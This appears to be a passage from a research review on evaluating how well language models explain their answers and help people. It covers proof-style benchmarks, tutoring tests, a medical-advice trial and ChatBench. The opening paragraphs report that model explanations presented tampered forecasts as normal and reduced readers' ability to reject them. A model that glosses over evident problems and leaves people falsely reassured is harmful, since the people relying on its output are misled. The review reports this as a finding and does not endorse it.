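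In the last experiment, the researchers altered past electricity use so it no longer fitted the season, for example by making use unusually low in winter weeks. The explanations described the resulting forecasts as if nothing were wrong, and readers were half as successful at rejecting those forecasts. If normal and tampered cases were equally common, overall accuracy would fall only from 62.5% to about 57%.

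The explanations seem to have made readers less suspicious in general, not worse at telling good forecasts from bad. Without an explanation, readers rejected 5% of the normal forecasts and 30% of the tampered ones. With an explanation, those rates fell to 1.7% and 15%. A household might hardly notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone whose job is to catch bad data.

Lukassen and colleagues think people might do even worse, because fluent writing may sway them more than it sways models. But people might also benefit more from the explanations, which are meant for readers who can't interpret the calculated contributions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could presumably interpret those numbers directly, so a prose version would have added little.

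## Benchmarks that score explanation apart from correctness

Correctness can distort a solution's explanation score in either direction. People tend to find correct solutions more helpful, but a wrong solution may look clearer because it skips the hard part. Some benchmarks therefore compare only correct solutions. Others give each model one score for solving problems and another for explaining them.

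### Correct responses and helpful ones

*Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, shows how closely explanation quality and correctness go together when an evaluation doesn't separate them. Participants ranging from undergraduates to professors were asked to prove undergraduate-level theorems with help from one of three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4), without knowing which. They asked the model whatever they liked, then rated each response from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness.

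Across 261 rated responses, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, but the two scores sometimes differed. One response full of errors scored 2 for correctness but 4 for helpfulness because it outlined a correct proof and named a theorem the proof needed. Other responses scored 6 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, in some cases because they were too wordy. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who tested GPT-4 for the study, described a typical case. When asked for a network of eight points, each joined to three others, GPT-4 would list every point and connection and then confirm for each point that it had three neighbors.

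The 0.83 correlation may overstate the link between correctness and helpfulness, because the same person rated both. Some participants who doubted they could solve a problem rated wrong responses as completely correct, and presumably found those responses more helpful than they should have. The correlation also includes both right and wrong responses, so it doesn't measure how much correct responses differ in quality.

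### Five measures of a correct proof

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* with a benchmark called ProofRank. It has 382 high-school competition problems, each with a known final answer. Models must write a full proof, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B checks that the answer is right and that every step follows. A model's accuracy is the share of its proofs that pass both checks.

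The researchers compare two models only on problems that both solved. A long calculation may be unavoidable in one problem and clumsy in another, so a fixed scale would be hard to apply. Weaker models also solve mostly the easier problems, so a simple average would inflate their scores.

ProofRank has five measures:

- **Conciseness** is how little of the text one could cut without changing the argument.
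- **Computational ease** is how far the proof avoids heavy algebra and long lists of cases.
- **Cognitive simplicity** is how easy the argument is to follow, given the techniques it uses and the connections the reader has to make.
- **Diversity** is how much a model's approach varies over four attempts at the same problem.
- **Adaptivity** is how often a model can prove the result by a method that the user requests.

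To measure conciseness, GPT-OSS-120B shortens each proof as much as it can while keeping the logic intact. If |p| is the number of words in the original and |p̃| the number in the shortened version, the compressibility ratio is

C(p) = |p| / |p̃|.

Suppose a 300-word proof shrinks to 150 words and a 600-word proof shrinks to 500. Their ratios of original to shortened length are 2.0 and 1.2, so the second proof counts as more concise even though it is twice as long. Two ratios that differ by no more than 10% of the larger one count as a tie.

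For computational ease and cognitive simplicity, GPT-OSS-120B reads two proofs and picks the better one. For diversity, it groups a model's correct proofs by technique. If P₁ to P_q are the shares of proofs in each group, the score is the entropy

H = −(P₁ log P₁ + … + P_q log P_q).

Four proofs by the same technique score 0. Three by one technique and one by another score 0.56, using natural logarithms.

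Adaptivity matters for teaching. A sixth-grader, for example, couldn't follow a geometry proof that uses complex numbers. The researchers collected 445 techniques from human solutions and asked each model to use them. A model succeeds only if its proof is correct and depends on the technique.

### Accuracy and the style of proofs

A statistical model turns the comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. A lead of 242 points means winning about 65% of comparisons, and a lead of 1,800 means winning about 99%.

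| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 463 | 852 | 1096 | 1227 | 1314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
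| Kimi K2.5 | 53.5% | 1463 | 1215 | 1098 | 1253 | 1067 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 1383 | 1064 | 1098 | 1179 | 999 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 1345 | 1151 | 1145 | 1194 | 1168 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 1407 | 990 | 1184 | 1129 | 1031 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.8% | 1117 | 1260 | 1247 | 1094 | 1025 |
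| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were 1.4 times as long. Gemini often restated the goal, spelled out each step in great detail and then restated the result.

Petrov and colleagues report that the ranking by adaptivity correlates at 0.89 with the ranking by accuracy. This is partly by definition, because a wrong proof can't count as adaptive. The correlations for the other four measures are only 0.2 to 0.4, and the researchers conclude that these measures reflect something that correctness doesn't.

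Yet the three most accurate models have the highest rating on all five measures except diversity. This seems more consistent with the rival view from the start of the report, that models explain better as they improve.

Both can be true because the pattern changes below the top three. Among the other ten models, the more accurate ones tended to write proofs with heavier calculation and harder arguments. The rank correlation with accuracy is about −0.6 for both computational ease and cognitive simplicity, and about −0.3 for conciseness. The top three's strong results and the decline among the other ten partly cancel out, leaving a weak positive correlation overall. But this split was chosen after seeing the results, and ten models are too few to be sure of the decline.

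Thirteen models are also too few to show that the overall link is weak. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.70. Removing just two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, would raise the correlation between conciseness and accuracy from about 0.2 to 0.5.

Qwen3-8B, a small model included as a weak baseline, provides better evidence that simple writing doesn't require high accuracy. It solved only 8.1% of the problems, but its cognitive simplicity rating was 1324, close to GPT-5.4's leading 1338.

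A high rating doesn't always mean a better explanation either. Petrov and colleagues say that adaptivity is the only scale with one end that is better for every reader. An expert may want the shortest argument, while a beginner may need the detail that makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs so long.

### Wrong proofs that look simple

When the researchers reran the comparison with wrong and incomplete proofs included, ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases for the five most accurate models and rose in 26 of 32 for the other eight. Each model was rated on four measures, leaving out adaptivity because it requires correctness. On computational ease, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 376 points, while Step-3.5-Flash gained 326 and took the lead. Step-3.5-Flash's wrong proofs often gave a high-level argument that didn't work, which made them look short and simple.

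This is a strong reason to require correctness before scoring style, but the requirement has two drawbacks. People reading a proof in practice don't know whether it is correct, and ProofRank can't measure whether a clear style helps them find an error. The requirement also excludes responses like the one in Collins and colleagues' study that was wrong but still useful.

### Asking for a different style

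The ratings describe how models write by default. To see what they can do on request, the researchers instructed 11 of the models to change their style.

| Instruction | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy (points) | Largest loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the proof easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 | 14.7 |
| Use lighter calculation | +250 | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| Be more concise | +634 | −5.5 | 15.6 |
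| Be much more concise | +1,114 | −10.9 | 31.7 |

Asking for an easier proof reduced accuracy only a little, but it also helped little. With a gain of 66 points, the judge would prefer the new version about 54% of the time. Asking for a much shorter proof helped far more but also reduced accuracy far more, especially for GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost 31.7 points.

This loss resembles the legibility tax in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment but has a different cause. The shortened proofs often left out important steps or stated them without justification, so they failed the completeness check. The models may have been just as good at finding the answers.

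Asking for several methods in one response raised the average number of distinct methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39, but scores fell by a median of 11 points. Models that did this well also tended to have high adaptivity, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Their default diversity hardly predicted how many methods they could produce when asked.

### How people judged the proofs

Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with International Mathematical Olympiad-level experience compared pairs of proofs to validate the judge. They scored agreement as 100% when two people gave the same verdict, 50% when only one of them called a tie, and 0% when they disagreed outright.

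| Measure | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the automatic measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |

The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. However, people barely agreed on conciseness, the measure on which the models differ most. The annotators said that proofs were wordy in different ways and that they had no systematic way to weigh them. A mechanical definition avoids that difficulty but may not match what any particular reader finds tedious. Counting words did worse, with 42.3% agreement.

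One problem is to find how many rooks fit on a 2025 × 2025 board if none may attack four others. A 653-word proof uses the facts that each rook away from the border must have an empty border square in line with it, and that no two such rooks can share one. So there can be at most 8,096 rooks, the number of border squares. A 526-word proof reaches the same bound by defining several sets of rooks and counting their overlaps. Both annotators found the longer proof wordier, but also simpler, more elegant and more insightful.

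Nobody tested whether readers understood the proofs, found errors in them or could apply their ideas to another problem. Petrov and colleagues leave for future work studies with different audiences, from school students to research mathematicians.

### Separate scores for solving and teaching

Tutoring benchmarks come closer to measuring what a learner needs, though most also rely on judge models. In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) had ten models write short tutorials for about 2,000 illustrated school science questions. GPT-4o played the student and rated each tutorial from 1 to 5 for clarity, logical order, suitability for schoolchildren and encouragement to reason.

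CogVLM2 answered 97% of the questions correctly but scored only 2.30 as a tutor. GPT-4o answered 87% correctly and scored 4.88, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 82% correctly and scored 4.71. Liu and colleagues conclude that skill at solving problems is necessary for good tutoring but not sufficient.

The claim that solving ability is not sufficient for good tutoring depends on trustworthy scores, but GPT-4o gave itself the highest score and its smaller version the next highest, and no human rated the tutorials. The researchers also suspect that some models had seen the questions in training, in which case their high accuracy would partly reflect memorization. The evidence that solving ability is necessary is weaker, since the two best tutors were well behind CogVLM2 at solving.

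Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on pairs of better and worse tutorials. One of their methods raised its tutoring score from 1.68 to 3.08. Before this training, when asked which bird has a beak for tearing meat, the model gave only the correct answer, the bateleur, a kind of eagle. Afterward, it wrote a neat step-by-step tutorial that ended with the wrong answer, the roseate spoonbill, a wading bird. This example suggests that a model can learn the form of a good explanation without getting the content right.

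*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) measures how models respond to a student's mistake in mathematics. The researchers trained a scoring model to rate hints and guiding questions above replies that give away the answer, then recorded how often a model's reply scored higher than a human teacher's. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 88% of problems by itself, but its replies outscored the teacher's in only 6% of comparisons. The researchers describe a trade-off between expertise and teaching.

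Their full results don't show a general trade-off between solving and teaching. LearnLM, which Google trained for tutoring, had the highest solving score of the eight models (94%) and tied for the highest teaching score (64%). Across all eight, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.2. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed good teaching behaviors, so its lower score partly reflected its default style.

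These scores also reward withholding the answer, which may help a student but would frustrate a colleague who wants to check a finished solution. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) found that the general models that improved students' success rate the most also often gave away the solution. The tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 rarely did, but it improved the success rate much less.

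### Human graders in Nepal

In *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), human graders familiar with Nepal's school curriculum marked four models' answers to science and mathematics questions for grades 5 to 10. They counted an answer as clear if it was logically organized, free of jargon and suitable for the student's grade.

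| Model | Correct solution | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.1% | 77.5% |

Acharya and colleagues call the gap between the columns the "Expert's Curse". Models skipped logical steps or used university-level vocabulary in explanations meant for ten-year-olds, as an expert might after forgetting what it was like not to know the subject.

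The gap shows that many correct answers were unclear, but not that clarity is a separate capability. The two tests may differ in difficulty, and the models rank almost the same on both. Kimi K2 comes last on each, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o switch places, with clarity scores 0.3 points apart. Acharya and colleagues don't report how many questions or graders they used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

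They also found that the models did worst on grade 5 mathematics, which they attribute to the difficulty of explaining things simply. But that score combines all seven of their measures, including whether the examples suited Nepalese students, so it doesn't measure clarity alone.

### Explaining with a diagram

*Explain with Visual Keypoints Like a Real Mentor!* (Park, Park et al., 2025) tests whether models can explain a solution using a diagram, as a teacher does by drawing an extra line on a triangle. Its benchmark, MathExplain, has 997 geometry and graph problems from a mathematics education company. In the main test, a model receives the correct answer and a list of additions to the diagram, and writes an explanation that refers to them. Supplying the answer reduces the advantage of models that are better at solving problems.

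GPT-4o rated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash highest and two specialized mathematics models lowest or nearly lowest. Three people with engineering degrees rated the explanations that three of the models wrote for 80 problems, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.78.

The researchers then withheld the answers. Each of the three models had to write an explanation and work out an answer from it.

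| Model | Explanation rated correct (1 to 5) | Geometry answers right | Graph answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.60 | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.41 | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| Math-PUMA | 1.27 | 29.0% | 25.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, and Park and colleagues suggest that the ability to explain may be linked to the ability to solve. However, the test itself makes some link likely, because each model had to base its answer on the explanation it had written, even if that explanation was bad. With only three models, two unrelated measures would also give the same order by chance one time in six.

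Accuracy and explanation quality also matched less closely on some questions. On multiple-choice geometry, Math-PUMA got 40.8% right, close to Qwen2.5-VL's 44.0%, though its explanations were far worse overall. Math-PUMA is a specialized mathematics model, and in an earlier part of the study it often tried to solve the problem instead of describing useful additions to the diagram, as the prompt requested.

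## The medical advice trial of 1,298 people

The benchmarks in the last section mostly give a model a complete problem. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach pain has to describe the problem herself, often without knowing which details matter, and then decide what to do with the reply. Bean and colleagues measured how well people do this in a trial published in February 2026. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

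### Design and results

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. They revised each one until all three agreed on the right course of action from five options: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what was important.

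Bean and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

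Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, then chose a course of action and named every condition they considered relevant. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They counted the conditions in a response as correct if at least one was on the doctors' lists. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
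|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person with the model chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming conditions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group named conditions correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for chatbot users. The control group also had help, so the trial doesn't show how well people do without any, which is needed to calculate the gain ratio.

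The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models alone and their users in identifying conditions. It didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for the course of action, where everyone had to choose one option. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that question, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users could be due to chance.

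The trial is only weak evidence that helping people is a distinct capability from performing well alone, because the models ranked similarly in both settings. Command R+ was the least accurate at identifying conditions alone, and its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Llama 3 and GPT-4o swapped the top two places between settings, but their users' results were too close to show which model helped more.

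### Following the information through a conversation

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell at least another 34 points in the participants' final answers, so more than half of the total drop came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition.

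Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own, and the other nine never did.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes two conversations from the trial that show how much the details a participant gives can affect the advice. Both participants had a scenario about a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. The other added that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going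 to the emergency room.

The first participant left out the sudden onset, but GPT-4o could have asked about it. It arguably had enough information to advise urgent care anyway, since a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can indicate meningitis. Bean and colleagues present the two conversations as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The first conversation could therefore count as an omission by the participant, a failure by GPT-4o to ask, or a mistake by GPT-4o about what the participant had already written.

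Some of the models' mistakes were clearer. In two of the 30 transcripts, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia."

When a model mentioned the correct condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random. Someone who copied every suggestion would have named a correct condition about 69% of the time.

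A transcript that Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, reproduce from the trial suggests why choosing was hard. The participant is playing a 26-year-old new mother:

1. The participant asks for urgent medical help. The model replies that it can't give medical advice.
2. The participant describes exhaustion and breathlessness after minor activity. The model names angina and heart attack as possible causes.
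3. The participant adds that she nearly fainted, that a friend thinks she looks pale and may have postnatal depression, and asks for all the possible causes and which service to use. The model lists dehydration, heat exhaustion, anemia and low blood sugar, and advises seeing a doctor.
4. The participant asks whether this is urgent. The model recommends prompt medical advice if she is getting worse or has persistent concerns.

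This was probably the trial's anemia scenario, in which case the right answer was one of the four. But the model gave no reason to prefer it. It could have explained that women often become anemic after losing blood in childbirth, and that anemia would account for the paleness, breathlessness and exhaustion together. It also dropped angina and heart attack from the list without explaining why, and left the participant to judge the urgency.

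Amelung and colleagues had two experts rate this conversation and 11 others from the trial. The models' replies were generally polite, but they rarely included targeted questions and often left the user to organize the conversation. The 12 conversations were chosen partly for their length, so they may not be typical of the other 1,788.

### How far the trial can separate the causes

The trial can show when the right answer was lost, but not always why. The 26-point loss before a model mentioned a relevant condition combines the effects of participants leaving out information and models failing to ask for it or misunderstanding what they were told. The 34-point loss afterward combines the effects of poor explanations and poor choices.

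The role-playing may also have affected what people told the models. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Star, points out that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in severe pain may be more likely to mention how bad it is than someone reading about it. One participant also seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later.

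Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the conversation. They gave 600 people in Germany a description a real patient had written and asked whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Participants then saw a ready-made answer from ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks users a series of questions, and chose again. The researchers had entered the patient's details themselves, so participants couldn't leave anything out.

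Participants' accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT's answers (54.8% before, 54.2% after) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in an earlier test, so its answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the participants' initial accuracy and its own.

People can therefore fail to benefit from a chatbot even when it has all the details. ChatGPT may have communicated badly, or its advice may have been too inaccurate to help. In the team's earlier work, even the language models that beat laypeople did so only slightly. Ada's advantage doesn't seem to come from better explanations, since interviewees thought both systems explained too little.

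### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical models on exam questions, which is much cheaper than running a trial with people. Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, on the same conditions as their scenarios. Each model's score on these questions was largely uncorrelated with its users' score on the matching scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

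Exam questions already contain the facts a doctor would need. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that they therefore skip the stage where a patient has to put the case into words.

Researchers can test that stage with a simulated patient, without recruiting anyone. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations with the three models. They told it to act as though it had no medical knowledge and to keep its messages short.

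The simulated patients did better than people, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

More importantly, their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. If they had matched people, a 10-point difference in their scores between two scenarios would have meant a 10-point difference in people's scores. People's scores differed by only about 2 to 3 points for the course of action, and there was no relationship for conditions. These estimates come from just ten scenarios per model, but their margins of error are small enough to rule out a close match.

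The simulated patients scored 60.7% on conditions, 34 points below what the models scored when given the full scenario. Human inattention therefore can't be the only reason that information gets lost in conversation.

Newer simulators are designed to behave more like real patients. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), simulated patients are vague about details such as where a symptom is and when it began, and clinicians found them more realistic than the original version. The simulated users in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) follow patterns from 10,965 real conversations with chatbots. These changes address a real weakness, but a simulated patient who seems realistic may still not predict how people will score. *ProMed* (2025) calls its simulator reliable because its replies are relevant and factual. That is an even less suitable test, because people in the trial often failed by leaving out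 relevant facts.

### Newer models and more questions

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and OpenAI told reporters it has since phased out its model from the trial. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Star, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would also do better.

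Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested how accurately 22 ChatGPT models advised where to seek care in 45 cases. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

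Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the ChatGPT Health test forced the tool to pick from four options and prevented it from asking questions. The objection is fair, because a chatbot could make up for what people leave out by asking questions. But neither the test nor the comparison of 22 models had members of the public use the advice.

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot works better when it asks more questions. They built a "Wayfinding AI" at Google by training Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for missing details, and 130 people used both it and the ordinary model for their own health questions. The Wayfinding AI asked clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary model. Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary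 model. Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future.

Whether people respond to a chatbot's questions also depends on how it asks them. When an early version asked several questions before giving its answer, all ten participants replied to at least one. When a later version mixed questions into long answers, only one in ten did. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical." The researchers then put the answer and the questions in separate columns, so the final results reflect both the new layout and the new model.

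Asking more questions may not be enough if the model doesn't use the answers well. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examines 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them the model never asked the decisive questions, but in 40% it had enough information and still hedged or gave only generic advice.

None of these studies shows whether the gap has narrowed. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than correct decisions, and when people ask about their own health, there is no known correct answer to compare with.

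A much larger trial in China could provide better evidence. In Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people each read one of 48 scenarios and answered without help, then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also tested the DeepSeek model alone, so they could calculate how much of its advantage reached its users. The trial finished in July 2025, but its registry entry gives no results.

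## ChatBench and the separation of solo skill from skill with AI

In the medical trial, exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with a model, but the trial had only ten scenarios. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison on 396 exam questions, which people and two models answered separately and together. Riedl and Weidmann then used those answers to estimate each person's skill at working alone and, separately, their skill at working with AI. Their results are good evidence that people differ in how well they use AI, but much weaker evidence that models differ in how well they help.

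### Turning exam questions into conversations

ChatBench uses 228 questions in mathematics, from elementary school to college level, 84 in physics and 84 about moral judgments. They come from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. One question is which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred.

Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people online. Each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each correct answer. They could talk to the chatbot however they liked, but they had to send at least one message per question and couldn't copy and paste the question.

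The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two conditions for the nine questions:

- **Answer first:** the person answers each question alone, then answers it again with the chatbot.
- **Direct to AI:** the person can use the chatbot immediately.

The first condition shows how the same person's answer changes with help. But someone who has already chosen an answer may use the chatbot differently, so the researchers included the second condition, which is probably closer to everyday use.

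ChatBench also measured each model's solo accuracy in two ways, with 50 attempts per question. In the letter-only test, which is common on public leaderboards, the model could output only A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, it received the question and the options and could write anything, including its working.

The table averages the results over all 396 questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
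|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| Model alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| People with the model, direct to AI | 78% | 69% |
| People with the model, answer first | 78% | 73% |

For each model and subject, Chang and colleagues compared the accuracy of people using the model with the accuracy of the model alone. The two differed by 21 percentage points on average when the model answered with only a letter, and by 10 when it answered in free text. People using a model sometimes did worse than the model alone and sometimes better. GPT-4o alone got 97% of the physics questions right in free text, but people using it got only 84%. Llama alone got 49% of the moral questions right, and people using it got 72% to 74%, which was no better than the 79% they got without it.

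Solo accuracy was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right. Across questions, free-text accuracy and joint accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45. Few people answered each question with each model, which adds noise, but the researchers calculate that noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94.

### How the answers changed

In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If people started with 60 of 100 answers right, they would gain about 22 right answers, lose 6, and finish with 76.

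To find out how people ended up with wrong answers, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone in free text. They found more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o still got such a question wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In 21% it had given a wrong answer, and in 43% no clear answer at all. (Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these figures depend on its judgment.)

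In 69% of these conversations, the person's first real message to GPT-4o did not closely restate the question. People often asked a related question or left out a fact the model needed. An unconvincing explanation is therefore a likely cause mainly in the 36% of cases where the model gave the right answer and the person chose another. In the medical trial, by contrast, more than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

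The ban on copying probably made this problem worse. Someone who can paste a whole question into a chatbot should get replies closer to those in the free-text test.

Chang and colleagues also tried replacing the people with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. The simulated user's accuracy on each question when working with the chatbot correlated with people's at 0.41 when the chatbot was GPT-4o and 0.39 when it was Llama. Training the simulated user on real conversations about other questions raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.65. But the chatbots' free-text scores already correlated with people's results on these questions at 0.49 and 0.61, so the simulated user added little for Llama. The researchers trained and tested the simulated user with the same two chatbots, so its usefulness for judging a new model is unknown.

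### Ability minus difficulty

Percentages of right answers mix up how skilled people are with how hard their questions were. Someone who gets one of three college mathematics questions right may be better at mathematics than someone who gets two of three elementary ones. Item response theory, a set of methods developed for scoring exams, separates the two. In its simplest form, it gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale, and assumes that

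probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if her ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from everyone's answers.

Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities. For person i and question j, their model is

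alone: probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

with AI: probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the person's solo ability and κᵢ is her collaborative ability, meaning how well she does with AI. The parameter βⱼ is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γⱼ is how much that difficulty changes when AI is available.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 and AI lowers it by 0.4. Ana has a solo ability of 0.5 and a collaborative ability of 1.5. Alone, her ability minus the difficulty is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, so her chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. With AI, the difficulty falls to 0.6 and the difference is 1.5 − 0.6, or 0.9, so her chance is 1 / (1 + e^−0.9), or about 71%.

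Ben has the same solo ability as Ana but a collaborative ability of only 0.6. His chance is also 38% alone but rises only to 50% with AI. If many pairs of people differ like Ana and Ben, a model with one ability per person can't describe the data.

### Two abilities in each person

Riedl and Weidmann fitted this model to 11,008 answers from 667 people. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.64 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.79). Solo ability therefore accounts for only about 41% of the variation in collaborative ability. Even at the top of the interval, it would leave 38% unexplained.

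They also tested whether the model needed the second ability. They fitted one version with a single ability per person and another with two, then compared how much probability each gave to answers not used to fit it. The two-ability version scored 50.9 higher on a logarithmic scale, about five times the standard error of 10.2. Among people with six solo answers, it scored 21.0 higher, with a standard error of 7.4.

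This is strong evidence that the second ability exists, but including it only slightly improves the prediction of any single answer. Averaged over thousands of answers, it raises the probability given to the person's actual answer by roughly 1% or less.

People who did worse on their own gained the most from AI, and the spread in ability shrank by 59%. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

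### Inferring what the AI knows

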